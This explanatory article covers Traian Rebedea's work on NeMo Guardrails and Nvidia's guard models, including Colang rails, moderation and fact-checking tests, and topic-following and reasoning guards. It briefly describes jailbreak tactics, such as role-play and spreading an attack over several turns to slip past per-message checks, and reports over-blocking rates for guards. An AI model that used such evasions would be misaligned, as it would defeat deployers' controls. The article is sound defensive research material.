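# Traian Rebedea and NeMo Guardrails: programmable safety rules for language models

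## Traian Rebedea and the idea of a guardrail

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from the chip company Nvidia for building chatbots that follow certain rules. It works with large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer by predicting the next words. A guardrail, or rail for short, is a specific constraint on what an LLM application may take in, say or do. Developers write these constraints and place them between the model and the user. Nvidia launched the toolkit in April 2023, according to Tech Newsday's *Nvidia introduces NeMo Guardrails to safeguard AI applications* (2023). Later that year, *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) described the design and the first tests. Traian Rebedea and Razvan Dinu contributed equally and are joint first authors of the paper, whose five authors were all at Nvidia.

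### From student chats to dialogue systems

Traian Rebedea is a principal research scientist at Nvidia and an associate professor at the Politehnica university in Bucharest, according to *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (Rebedea, Derczynski and colleagues, 2025), the abstract of a conference tutorial. His university profile, *Traian Eugen Rebedea*, lists the same academic rank. His field is natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He defended his doctorate at Politehnica in 2013, on ways to give students detailed feedback on their chat and forum conversations for a course.

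Like his later work on AI safety, this required getting a machine to follow a conversation. In some Politehnica courses, groups of about four students debated a subject in an online chat for an hour or two, and a tutor then graded the transcript. Reading it took at least as long as the chat had, and sometimes twice as long, because several threads ran at once and it was hard to see who was answering whom. *A Polyphonic Model and System for Inter-animation Analysis in Chat Conversations* (Trausan-Matu and Rebedea, 2010) presents a system that looks for unstated links between messages, estimates how involved each student was in solving the problem, and proposes grades. *PolyCAFe* (Trausan-Matu, Dascalu and Rebedea, 2014) develops this work into a set of tools for tutors and students.

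*Designing a Chat-bot that Simulates an Historical Figure* (Haller and Rebedea, 2013) describes how to pick out the most important facts from texts about a person's life and use them to build a chatbot intended for middle-school classes. Before Nvidia, Rebedea co-founded one company, Roboself, and was chief data scientist at another, Wholi, working on dialogue systems and information retrieval.

Rebedea and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that chatbots for practical tasks traditionally had two parts. One part sorts each message into an "intent" from a fixed list, such as a request to check a balance. The other, the dialogue manager, looks up the next step and picks a reply from a closed set. Such a bot stays on topic, but it is rigid, and every new topic takes design work. LLMs, by contrast, can discuss nearly anything, including subjects their owners would rather they avoided. NeMo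 Guardrails puts something like a dialogue manager back on top of an LLM, a comparison Nvidia also made in its launch post. The project followed naturally from Rebedea's years of work on the structure of conversations.

### Romanian models, and what retraining takes

Alongside his Nvidia work, Rebedea is one of the technical coordinators of OpenLLM-Ro, which aims to bring together the people who build open Romanian language models and to collect those models in one place. Politehnica, the University of Bucharest and the Institute for Logic and Data Science started the project. Their researchers worked unpaid, Politehnica supplied the computing power, and the bank BRD Groupe Société Générale was the main partner. In the launch statement, which Malta's digital innovation authority (MDIA) carries in English translation, Rebedea said the effort would need more good, curated Romanian data and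 more graphics processors for training.

The first technical report, *OpenLLM-Ro* (2024), presented a Romanian model that the team adapted from Meta's Llama 2. *Vorbești Românește?* (Masala, Ilie-Ablachim and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Mistral, Gemma and newer versions of Llama. Rebedea is the last of its thirteen authors. The work shows roughly what it takes to change a model's behavior by training. For the Llama 2 version, a small model with 7 billion parameters, the team trained on a fifth of a collection of about 40 million Romanian documents, then on instructions and conversations from a set of about 2.7 million, largely machine translations from English.

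### The problem in 2023

One use proposed in the OpenLLM-Ro launch statement is a chatbot that guides a company's customers through the steps of using a product. Suppose a bank deploys such a chatbot, built on a general-purpose LLM, and decides that it must not discuss politics. Rebedea and colleagues also use political questions as an example in the 2023 paper, and Nvidia's *NeMo Guardrails* page on the code-sharing site GitHub still lists "not talking about politics" among the things a rail can do.

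The bank worries that the assistant may drift off its subject. The Decoder's *Guardrails for ChatGPT* gives the examples of a support chatbot that recommends a competitor's products, or writes an essay on free will because a customer asked for one. The assistant may also make up facts such as interest rates, an error that researchers call hallucination. And some customers will try to jailbreak it, which means writing an input to make a model ignore its safety training or rules. For instance, a customer might ask the assistant to play a candidate in a television debate and stay in character whatever happens.

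Training a new model for each rule is impractical. According to Rebedea and colleagues, alignment training (further training that makes a model more helpful and less harmful) usually needs a large set of human-rated responses for every rail, and the people running the application cannot easily change the result afterwards. A bank that wants a new rule in place within days will not retrain a model to get it. If the bank rents its LLM from another company, it may have no access to the model's internals.

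### Four places to put the rule

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, and the user who sends it questions. Here the developer is an AI lab, the deployer is the bank, and the user is a customer. The ban on politics can be put in four places, and who can change it depends on where it is.

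An **embedded rail** is a constraint trained into the model's weights, for example by alignment training, so it acts as the model composes its answer. If the lab has trained its model not to take sides between parties, the assistant will probably decline to recommend one. But the bank did not choose that rule and cannot extend it to all political talk unless it can train the model. Rebedea and colleagues also mention prompt tuning, which takes less computation. A developer trains a small block of numbers that goes before every input and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The bank could embed its own rail this way if it had the necessary access to the model, but it would need training examples and would have to repeat the training if it changed models.

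A **system prompt** is text that the deployer puts ahead of the conversation, usually where the customer can't see it. The bank adds a line telling the assistant not to discuss politics, and can reword it in a minute. The model reads that line along with whatever the customer types. The instruction works only if the model gives the bank's line more weight than the customer's, which it learns to do in training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives a developer's message priority over a user's when the two conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

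How much an instruction achieves therefore varies with the model, as the Romanian project shows. Masala and colleagues counted how many of 160 answers to a set of Romanian questions were in Romanian. The Llama 2 chat model gave 21. Prompting it to answer in Romanian raised the count to 45, and training raised it to 160. For a Mistral model, prompting alone raised the count from 27 to 154, almost as high as training did. The newer Llama 3.1 gave all 160 in Romanian without either. Answering in the right language is much easier than resisting a determined customer, though, and nobody in this test was trying to make the model switch languages.

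A **guard model** is a separate model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It can check the customer's message before the assistant's LLM receives it, or check the answer before the customer sees it. *TRACE* (2026), a test suite for the safety of reasoning models, lists the main families, including Llama Guard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and a guard model from Nvidia based on Llama 3.1. ShieldGemma checks for sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A polite question about which party to vote for fits none of these categories, so ShieldGemma would label it safe. That label would be correct, because politics is harmless nearly everywhere except at this bank, where it is off-limits. To block such questions, the guard model's maker would have to retrain it, or the bank would have to pick one that accepts categories from its user, as Alibaba's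 YuFeng-XGuard does.

Researchers grade these classifiers with three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged messages that should have been flagged, and recall is the share of messages needing a flag that got one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and is low if either precision or recall is low. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard model, notes that false positives may block legitimate speech while false negatives may let harmful content through. At the bank, a false positive might occur when a customer asks how a new tax on savings affects an account and is told that the assistant doesn't discuss politics.

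A **programmable rail** is a constraint that a developer writes outside the model and the application applies at runtime. NeMo Guardrails acts as a proxy, so the customer's message reaches the toolkit before the LLM is asked to answer it. The bank's developer uses Colang, the toolkit's modelling language, to write a rule that makes the bot say it cannot answer when a user asks about politics. The toolkit identifies the message as a political question, finds the rule and steers the reply accordingly. The bank can change the rule by editing a file, without involving the lab, and the customer has no access to that file.

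These four categories overlap. Rebedea and colleagues class prompting as the most common way of adding programmable rails, so by their account the bank's system prompt is already a programmable rail. It still deserves its own name, because with a system prompt alone, nothing outside the model checks whether the model complied. Guard models and programmable rails also overlap, since a guard model produces a label and other software has to decide what to do about it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) makes this distinction, describing Llama Guard as a model that filters inputs and outputs and NeMo Guardrails as a platform that deploys such models. According to Nvidia's *Guardrail Types*, part of the toolkit's current documentation, rails can act on the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, calls to outside tools and the final output. The bank could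 run a guard model on the input and keep its politics rule as a dialogue rail.

### Three claims for programmable rails

Rebedea and colleagues make three claims for rails of this kind: they are user-defined, independent of the underlying LLM, and interpretable.

The "user" in "user-defined" is the developer who uses the toolkit, so at the bank it means the bank's own programmers, not its customers. Developers can add rules quickly and tailor them to their company. A ban on politics, or on naming rival banks, matters to one company and would never be worth a lab's training run. Nvidia said that adding a critical new rule takes a few lines of code. But the bank can also delete a rule whenever it wants. Ansari finds that the tools now available for controlling models in use work only when the deployer cooperates.

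Independence means the bank could replace its LLM with another company's and keep its rules. It also gives some protection if somebody alters the model. According to Ansari's analysis, controls outside a model can survive further training that removes the safeguards inside it. However, the 2023 paper explains that the toolkit relies on an LLM to work out what a message means, and that the team wrote separate prompts for different LLMs to get this to work. The bank's rules would therefore carry over to a new model unchanged, but the toolkit may apply them more or less reliably.

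Interpretability is the claim with the most obvious appeal to a bank. A compliance officer with no training in machine learning could read the politics rule and see what is supposed to happen, which nobody can do with a model's weights. But the officer can't tell from the rule which messages will count as political. If a customer asks whether the central bank is right to cut interest rates just before an election, whether the rule applies depends on how a language model classifies the question.

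## How NeMo Guardrails works and what its tests found

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "Which party has the better plan for savers?" The question is political, but it also concerns savings, which the assistant ought to discuss. The bank's developer has tried to prepare for such questions with a few lines of Colang:

```
define user ask about politics
  "Who should I vote for?"
  "Is the government doing a good job?"
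  "What do you think of the new tax law?"
```

define flow
  user ask about politics
  bot inform cannot answer
```

"Ask about politics" is a canonical form, a short phrase for the meaning of a message. The lines in quotation marks are examples of messages with that meaning. The second block is a flow, a sequence of messages and events that the conversation should follow. This flow is a topical rail because it steers the subject of the conversation. Rebedea and colleagues designed Colang as a mix of English and Python so that a Python programmer could learn it from a few examples.

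### From question to reply

The toolkit first works out a canonical form for the customer's message. It keeps the developer's examples in a vector database, which stores each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It retrieves the examples nearest to the new message (five in the paper's sample prompt). For the question about savers, some may be political and others may come from a form such as "ask about savings accounts". The toolkit then builds a prompt from a general description of the assistant, a sample conversation in Colang, the retrieved examples with their canonical forms, and the conversation so far. The LLM continues the pattern by writing a canonical form for the last message.

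In NeMo Guardrails, the LLM can write any phrase to describe the user's intent, with the examples only as a guide, whereas a traditional chatbot must choose an intent from a fixed list. The LLM may write "ask about politics", which matches the rule, or "ask about party policies", which doesn't match exactly. This lets the assistant handle messages nobody planned for, but a rule can fail to trigger when it should.

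The next step depends on whether the canonical form matches a flow. If it does, the toolkit takes the step directly from the flow, in this case "bot inform cannot answer". If it doesn't, the LLM generates the step. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets, where the LLM should generate similar steps for a customer who wants a flight. This is less useful for a ban. If a political question doesn't match the bank's rule, the toolkit doesn't refuse by default, and the LLM may answer it.

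Finally, the LLM writes the reply, with the chosen step in its prompt. If the developer has written out the refusal word for word, the toolkit sends that text instead. These steps therefore take at most three LLM calls, and a political question that matches the flow and has a fixed reply needs only the first.

### Checking for harm and for errors

Flows can also run code. An execution rail runs code to check an input or output, for example for harmful content. In the 2023 version, the code for the built-in safety checks mostly asked an LLM an additional yes-or-no question.

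Input moderation, also called the jailbreak rail, uses a prompt to check whether the user's message would make a language model break moderation policies. Output moderation uses another to check whether the reply is "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person". If either check fails, the customer gets a standard notice instead of the answer. Each prompt contains one message without the rest of the conversation, so someone who spreads a jailbreak over several turns might get every message past the checks. Neither check would stop the question about savers, because it is harmless.

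The fact-checking rail is for assistants that answer from retrieved documents. It treats fact-checking as an entailment problem, in which the LLM receives the document as evidence and the reply as a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the evidence. If the bank's price list gives a monthly fee of €5 and the assistant quotes €3, the rail should catch the mistake. But it will approve a wrong fee that matches an out-of-date price list, because the LLM is prompted to use only the evidence.

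When there is no document to check an answer against, the hallucination rail sends the LLM the same question several times, at a setting that makes its answers vary. It then combines all but one of the answers and prompts the LLM to judge whether the remaining one agrees with them. The idea comes from an earlier method called SelfCheckGPT and works because invented details tend to change between attempts. The check therefore misses mistakes that the model repeats every time. In the paper's sample flow, the customer still sees a reply that fails the check, followed by a warning that it may be wrong.

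### The moderation test, and what 2% means

The first tests, in 2023, used models that are now several generations old. To test moderation, the team sampled 100 harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke bad answers, choosing among those that human raters had scored as most successful. Another 100 prompts came from a collection of genuine requests for help. The table shows the share of each group that went unanswered, either because the model refused or because a rail blocked the exchange.

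| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both rails | about 99% | 2% |

The rails greatly changed the results for the older model, which had little safety training. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they changed the result on about six prompts in 100.

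Even when the rails block only 2% of helpful prompts, most of the messages they block can be harmless, because most of a bank's customers are not attackers. If 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful (an assumption for illustration, not a figure from the paper), then at the rates for gpt-3.5-turbo with both rails, the assistant blocks 99 of the 100 harmful messages and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Two-thirds of the blocked messages are harmless, so precision is 0.33 despite a recall of 0.99, and the F1 score is about 0.50.

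The 2% figure is also imprecise. It comes from two blocked prompts out of 100, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. For the bank, that means anywhere from about 20 to about 700 wrongly blocked messages. The test also can't establish that gpt-3.5-turbo, with two false alarms, was better in this respect than text-davinci-003, with five.

In a much larger test, one input check flagged harmless messages far more often. Nvidia's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, reports a January 2024 comparison on ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 user inputs of which 7.2% were harmful. A prompt-based input check, using a longer prompt and the model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.16. That works out at roughly 3,300 harmless messages flagged, or 35% of all the harmless ones. The guard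 model Llama Guard flagged only about 160 harmless messages but missed more than half of the harmful ones (precision 0.67, recall 0.44). Nvidia called the prompt-based check "overly defensive". The model and prompt differ from those in the 2023 test, so this result doesn't refute the 2% figure, but a bank that relied on that figure could find far more harmless messages flagged than it expected.

### The fact-checking and hallucination tests

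To test the fact-checking rail, the team used MS MARCO, a collection of questions with answers and source passages. They had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers into similar-looking ones that the passage did not support, then tested equal numbers of each kind. Both OpenAI models judged about 80% of the pairs correctly. In Nvidia's November 2023 run, with 100 answers of each kind, gpt-3.5-turbo caught 89% of the unsupported answers but approved only 76% of the supported ones. At that rate, a system that withheld every answer the rail rejected would withhold about a quarter of its correct answers.

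The hallucination test had only 20 questions, each with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. The right response is to point out that the question has no answer. Without the rail, text-davinci-003 never did so, and the rail intercepted 70% of the questions. The paper is inconsistent about gpt-3.5-turbo, whose success rate rises from 65% to 95% in the main text but improves by 25% in the appendix. Nvidia's documentation gives 65% and 90%, which fits the appendix if the 25% means percentage points. The difference between 90% and 95% is one question out of 20.

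The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. All 20 were unanswerable, so the test could not measure how often the rail casts doubt on a correct answer. A made-up answer about an undersea city is also quite different from the error a bank worries about, which is a plausible but wrong interest rate.

### How the three claims hold up

Rebedea and colleagues claimed that programmable rails are user-defined, independent of the underlying LLM, and interpretable. Their test of topical rails is relevant to all three claims. They turned a public dataset of banking questions into a Colang application with 77 canonical forms and tested it on 231 messages, at most three per form. The figures below show the share of messages given the right canonical form. In the last column, when the LLM's phrase didn't exactly match any form, the toolkit accepted the most similar one if it was close enough.

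| Model | Exact match | With similarity matching |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| llama2-13b-chat | 0.76 | not reported |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| dolly-v2-3b | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The same rules ran on all five models, but their performance depended on the model. If a bank had moved from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo, which refused far more harmful prompts by itself, exact-match accuracy would have fallen by half. The newer model wasn't necessarily worse at understanding customers, because the drop came largely from its wider variety of phrases, and similarity matching recovered most of it. But somebody at the bank would have had to notice the problem, switch similarity matching on and choose a threshold. Nvidia also stated in its *Release Notes* for a 2025 version that it did not support advanced reasoning models with dialog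 rails, its later name for rails of this type.

The results also limit how much the rules' interpretability helps. Even the best model in the table gave about one message in five the wrong canonical form, and a readable politics rule does nothing if the LLM classifies the question about savers as one about savings accounts. Telling politics from banking should usually be easier than choosing among the 77 forms, which make fine distinctions within banking. A wrong form doesn't always lead to a wrong action either, since text-davinci-003 chose the right next step 83% of the time, more often than it found the right form. The toolkit can also show a developer the steps behind a reply, which a system prompt can't, so the bank could at least find out afterwards why its rule didn't apply.

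"User-defined" is the best supported of the three descriptions, though writing a rule is easier than supplying enough examples for it to work well. Accuracy for text-davinci-003 rose from 0.50 with one stored example per canonical form to 0.65 with three and 0.77 with all the available examples. The bank's three sample questions about politics are therefore a bare minimum.

Newer models did better. By March 2024, Google's gemini-1.0-pro had reached 0.89 on the banking data, according to Nvidia's documentation. That page has no results for more recent models.

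### Cost, speed and the move away from prompts

In 2023 the three-step process took about three times as long as a plain LLM call and cost about three times as much. The toolkit cannot run the steps in parallel because each one depends on the result of the one before. Moderation adds two more calls, and the hallucination rail adds several.

Much of the later development has aimed to reduce this cost. Version 0.6.0, the first beta, added a mode that does all three steps in a single call and another that relies on the vector database for the matching, according to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.6.0*. In Nvidia's tests with text-davinci-003 on the banking data, the single call found the right canonical form for 75% of messages, compared with 77% for separate calls.

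Nvidia also began to replace the yes-or-no prompts with specialised guard models. By April 2025 it had released three, for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection. It measured their effect in *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, using a sample company chatbot built on Llama 3.1 70B and 215 interactions it had compiled itself.

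| Configuration | Average response time | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.91 s | 75.0% |
| Plus content safety | 1.29 s | 83.0% |
| Plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 89.1% |
| Plus topic control | 1.44 s | 98.9% |

Half a second is much less than the threefold delay from 2023, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the newer configuration uses guard models to check messages before and after the main LLM call and skips the three-step Colang process. The newer figures are also the maker's own, on its own dataset, and an LLM did much of the grading, with people checking some of its verdicts. The published results don't show how often the system refused harmless requests, which mattered most in the bank example.

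Nvidia's *Engine Feature Support* compares the two engines the toolkit now has. The older one, LLMRails, runs Colang flows and nearly all of the built-in checks. The newer one, IORails, is built for speed and runs only checks on inputs, outputs and tools. Both can run several checks in parallel and stop as soon as one of them blocks the message. IORails can also start generating the reply while the input checks are still running, and discard it if a check fails. But it can't run flows like the bank's politics flow, which were central to the 2023 paper. To use the faster engine, the bank would have to replace that flow with a topic-control model.

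### Agents, adoption and the old warning

An assistant that can transfer money needs different rails from one that only talks. Version 0.17.0, released in October 2025, added support for tool calling and for LangGraph, a framework for building agents (LLM systems that take actions through outside software), according to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.17.0*. The toolkit can now inspect individual tool calls before they run, and the results they return. Nvidia's *Rail Engine Support* lists three ways to do this: matching text patterns, evaluating a fixed expression, or asking an LLM. With a fixed expression, the bank could block any transfer above €1,000, and the customer's wording would not change how the amount is evaluated. These checks work only on IORails. If the bank combines them with a Colang dialogue flow in one configuration, the toolkit reports an error and won't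 start.

The same page lists 36 built-in rails, many of which connect to products from other companies, such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. Red Hat has built the toolkit into its OpenShift AI platform. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) also uses a bank as its example. Without the rails, the bank's customer service agent might explain check fraud or help someone bake a chocolate cake.

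The latest release, 0.25.0, came out on November 19, 2026. pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* page lists 5.3 million total downloads and about 479,000 in the last 30 days. These figures include automated downloads from software builds and tests, so they are a poor measure of how many companies run the toolkit. In its Technology Radar, a regular guide to software tools, the consultancy Thoughtworks rated NeMo Guardrails "Assess" in April 2024, "Trial" in April 2025 and "Adopt" in November 2025, citing steady uptake among teams building anything from simple chatbots to complex agents. The toolkit is absent from the current edition, but that isn't a downgrade, because Thoughtworks doesn't review every earlier entry each time.

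For much of this period, companies were using the toolkit in production against Nvidia's advice. In the README for version 0.17.0, Nvidia still called it a beta and recommended against using it in production. Nvidia has since removed that warning. It now says the built-in rails "may or may not be suitable" for a given production use and leaves it to developers to make sure the rails meet the requirements.

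## Models trained to judge topic and content

The moderation rails of 2023 relied on a general-purpose LLM to judge messages and replies. In 2024, Rebedea and colleagues at Nvidia began training models specifically for this task. They described the work in three papers, one on topics, one on harmful content, and one on whether a guard model should reason before giving a verdict. Rebedea, Makesh Sreedhar and Christopher Parisien co-wrote all three and had also worked on the toolkit paper.

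### Learning to stay on topic

The bank's assistant needs to obey instructions about which subjects to discuss and which to turn away, a skill that *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) named topic-following. Rebedea is the second of five authors on the preprint and the first on the version published later that year.

LLMs wrote almost all of the training data. The team picked nine domains (health, banking, insurance, travel, taxes, law, education, computer troubleshooting and real estate), and GPT-4-turbo wrote 60 scenarios for each, such as scheduling an eye exam. For each scenario, it also wrote detailed instructions on what the assistant may discuss, what it must avoid and how the conversation should go. An LLM then wrote two conversations per scenario that followed these instructions, for a total of 1,080. It also wrote five "distractors" for each conversation,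 which are user messages that try to draw the assistant off topic, and chose where to insert them. For example, after the assistant confirms a flight booking, the user asks how to get a pilot's license. The team paired each distractor with a stock refusal and fine-tuned models on the result.

Developers write the instructions in plain English instead of the Colang used in NeMo Guardrails. The bank could write "Don't discuss parties or candidates, but do explain how tax changes affect our accounts", without sample questions or a flow. Sreedhar and colleagues call this more accessible and intuitive, which seems right. But a developer can no longer look up which canonical form a message received, because everything between the rule and the verdict happens inside the model.

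The team left banking out of the training data and used it for testing. The table gives F1 scores for spotting distractors.

| Model | Distractors written by GPT-4 | Distractors written by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.815 | 0.675 |
| Nvidia 43B model, before topic training | 0.337 | 0.179 |
| Nvidia 43B model, after topic training | 0.993 | 0.840 |

On the first set, GPT-4-turbo had a precision of 0.909 and a recall of 0.740, which gives an F1 score of about 0.82. It rarely refused a legitimate question, but it engaged with about a quarter of the distractors.

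The 0.993 score somewhat overstates the fine-tuned model's advantage. The scoring looked for phrases from a stock refusal, such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario". Every model was instructed to use that refusal, but only the fine-tuned one had been trained on it. A general model that steered the customer back to the topic in its own words could have been marked as failing.

The synthetic distractors were also easy. Two-thirds of them left the permitted subject entirely, such as a question about the history of the Federal Reserve in a chat about a bank account. So the team had two experts in dialogue systems write five new distractors for each of 20 banking dialogues, and every model did worse. People tend to write distractors that stay close to the conversation. After an assistant confirms a flight to Miami, a question about the best beaches nearby sounds like a natural next step,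 so it is harder to catch than a request for a good book. "Which party has the better plan for savers?" is another of these harder distractors, and the trained 43B model still missed about a quarter of them. A bigger model probably wouldn't fix this, since an 8B model with similar training got the best score on this set (0.885).

All of these models were chatbots that declined to answer, rather than separate guards. But the team also had the 43B model classify messages as toxic or not, using the instructions written for Llama Guard. It did about as well as Llama Guard on ToxicChat, without any training in content moderation. Checking whether a message is off-topic and checking whether it is harmful both involve comparing it with a written rule, and the later papers use this similarity.

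### Who decides what is harmful

The bank can decide what counts as off-topic, but the maker of a guard model for harmful content needs labels that many customers will accept. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) set out to collect such labels in *AEGIS2.0*. Rebedea is the fifth of its seven authors. One motive was commercial, because several existing datasets contained text generated by OpenAI's models, which limits their use in products.

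The safety taxonomy sorts harmful content into 12 core categories, including violence, threats, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. When harmful content fit none of them, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the problem in their own words. The team sorted those descriptions into nine finer categories, including malware, fraud, unauthorized advice, and one that combines politics, misinformation and conspiracy. The finer categories improved the trained guard model even when it only had to classify content as safe or unsafe.

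The dataset has 34,248 samples, about half of them prompts alone and half prompts with a response. At least three of the twelve annotators labelled each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time.

If 74% is the chance that two annotators made the same choice between safe and unsafe, then all three annotators agreed on about 61% of samples and split two to one on the other 39%. Replacing one annotator could have changed the label on those split samples. (If the figure counts agreement on the exact category, agreement on safe versus unsafe was higher.) But if every sample has a right answer and annotators make mistakes independently, the same 74% implies that each annotator is right about 85% of the time and the majority about 94% of the time.

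Neither assumption is safe for the hard cases. Ghosh and colleagues warn that annotators' personal views and cultural backgrounds may have influenced ambiguous judgments, and all twelve annotators lived in the United States. The team's guard scored an F1 of 0.868 on the dataset's own test prompts. This score measures how well the guard predicts the majority vote of a small group of people, and a gap of a point or two between guards on data like this could easily come from the labels.

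The response labels are further removed from human judgment. Annotators labelled whole exchanges, so a harmful request followed by a polite refusal counted as unsafe, although the refusal was fine. To label the response separately, the team had a "jury" of three LLMs vote on it whenever the human verdict was unsafe. Without the jury's labels, the guard's F1 score for responses on one outside benchmark fell from 0.753 to 0.511. But the team had picked the jury because its votes correlated well with the labels of WildGuard, an existing guard model, so the dataset's labels reflect some of WildGuard's judgments, including its mistakes.

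Annotators had a third option, "Needs Caution", for ambiguous content, which lets whoever runs the system decide whether to block it or let it through. That seems a sensible response to 74% agreement, because it records the doubt and the deployer knows the application. But it only works if the deployer notices the choice. In the sample prompts that Nvidia publishes for a later guard, "Needs Caution" is one of 22 harmful categories, which in effect blocks such content by default.

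A taxonomy also limits what a guard can detect. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audited 17 taxonomies and benchmarks, including a 14-category version of Aegis. They repeatedly list child abuse as something a model must not describe or encourage, but none has a category for a child who mentions, in the middle of a homework question, that an adult is hurting them. A guard might label that message unsafe and block it, which would be worse than doing nothing.

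### Whether a guard should reason first

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested whether a guard does better if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which neither earlier paper had done. They kept the underlying model fixed and were especially interested in custom policies, which are safety rules supplied when the guard is used and may differ from those it was trained on.

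They started with Llama 3.1 8B and WildGuardMix, a collection of about 92,000 labelled samples. For each training sample, they gave DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the harm categories and the correct label, and had it explain why the label was right. One version of the guard learned to produce the explanation and then the label, while another learned to produce only the label. The table shows average F1 scores.

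| Version of the guard | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies | Added time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 | none |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 | 170.7% |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 | 34.9% |
| Trained both ways, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 | about none |

Reasoning hardly matters on standard benchmarks. It helps more on custom policies, but almost all of that gain comes from CoSA, one of the two test sets. CoSA contains policies that allow what a guard would normally flag, such as slurs in a video game or graphic descriptions in legal work, and reasoning raised the score on it from 0.818 to 0.882. The score rose only from 0.871 to 0.876 on DynaGuardrail, which mostly contains extra prohibitions, such as a ban on financial or tax advice. So reasoning helped most when the guard had to set aside what it had learned in training. The bank's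 ban on politics looks much more like the policies in DynaGuardrail, so on this evidence the bank would gain very little from a guard that reasons.

Reasoning adds little time in absolute terms. On Nvidia's test hardware, a check took 0.019 seconds without reasoning and about 0.05 seconds with full reasoning. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence kept the whole gain on standard benchmarks but only about a quarter of the gain on custom policies. Training on only 5,000 examples with explanations matched training on the full set on standard benchmarks (0.842 against 0.841) and came close on custom policies (0.871 against 0.878).

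Adding the topic-following dialogues from *CantTalkAboutThis* to the training data helped about as much as reasoning had. The custom-policy score rose from 0.871 to 0.893 with full reasoning and from 0.854 to 0.876 with one-sentence reasoning. The second result roughly matched full reasoning without the dialogues, while adding a fifth as much time. Ghosh and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect with Aegis 2.0, where topic-following data raised the F1 score on medical advice, a category absent from the training taxonomy, from 0.895 to 0.941.

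Conversations about eye exams and flights help a guard enforce a new safety policy, probably because they force the model to use the rule. In an ordinary safety dataset, every sample comes with the same list of harms, so a model can learn to label messages correctly while ignoring the list. In the topic-following data, each scenario has its own instructions. A question about beaches is fine for a travel guide but off-limits for a booking agent, so a model can't get both right from the question alone.

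Results from a rival guard model partly support this explanation. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model on pairs that combine the same harmful text with two different questions, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. Adding those pairs raised the model's F1 score from 61.1% to 84.4% on a taxonomy it had not been trained on.

### A test that took the reasoning away

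In June 2026, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) challenged the case for reasoning. Na trained the same small Llama model twice on the same data, once with explanations and once with labels only, and the average F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42, respectively. LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that produces no text, reached 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation a reasoning guard uses.

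Na also tested whether the reasoning affected the verdict. Regenerating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs, and a simple probe of the model's internal state gave nearly the same confidence early in the explanation as at the end. The explanation therefore seems mostly to justify a verdict the model has already reached. The same is plausible for the Nvidia guards, because Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien also built their training explanations by starting from the correct label.

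A bank may care most about how many harmful messages a guard catches when it raises few false alarms. When Na set each guard's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless messages, LeanGuard still caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so changing its threshold gives little control over the balance between missed harmful messages and false alarms.

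But Na didn't test custom policies. All 13 test sets have fixed labels for whether a request is harmful, whether a response is harmful, or whether the model refused. The Nvidia paper had found that reasoning gained less than one point on that kind of test, so the two studies barely disagree. The Nvidia paper's larger gain was on custom policies, and Na expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply. LeanGuard takes only a prompt and a response, so the bank could not give it a rule about politics without retraining it.

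### Nvidia's current guards

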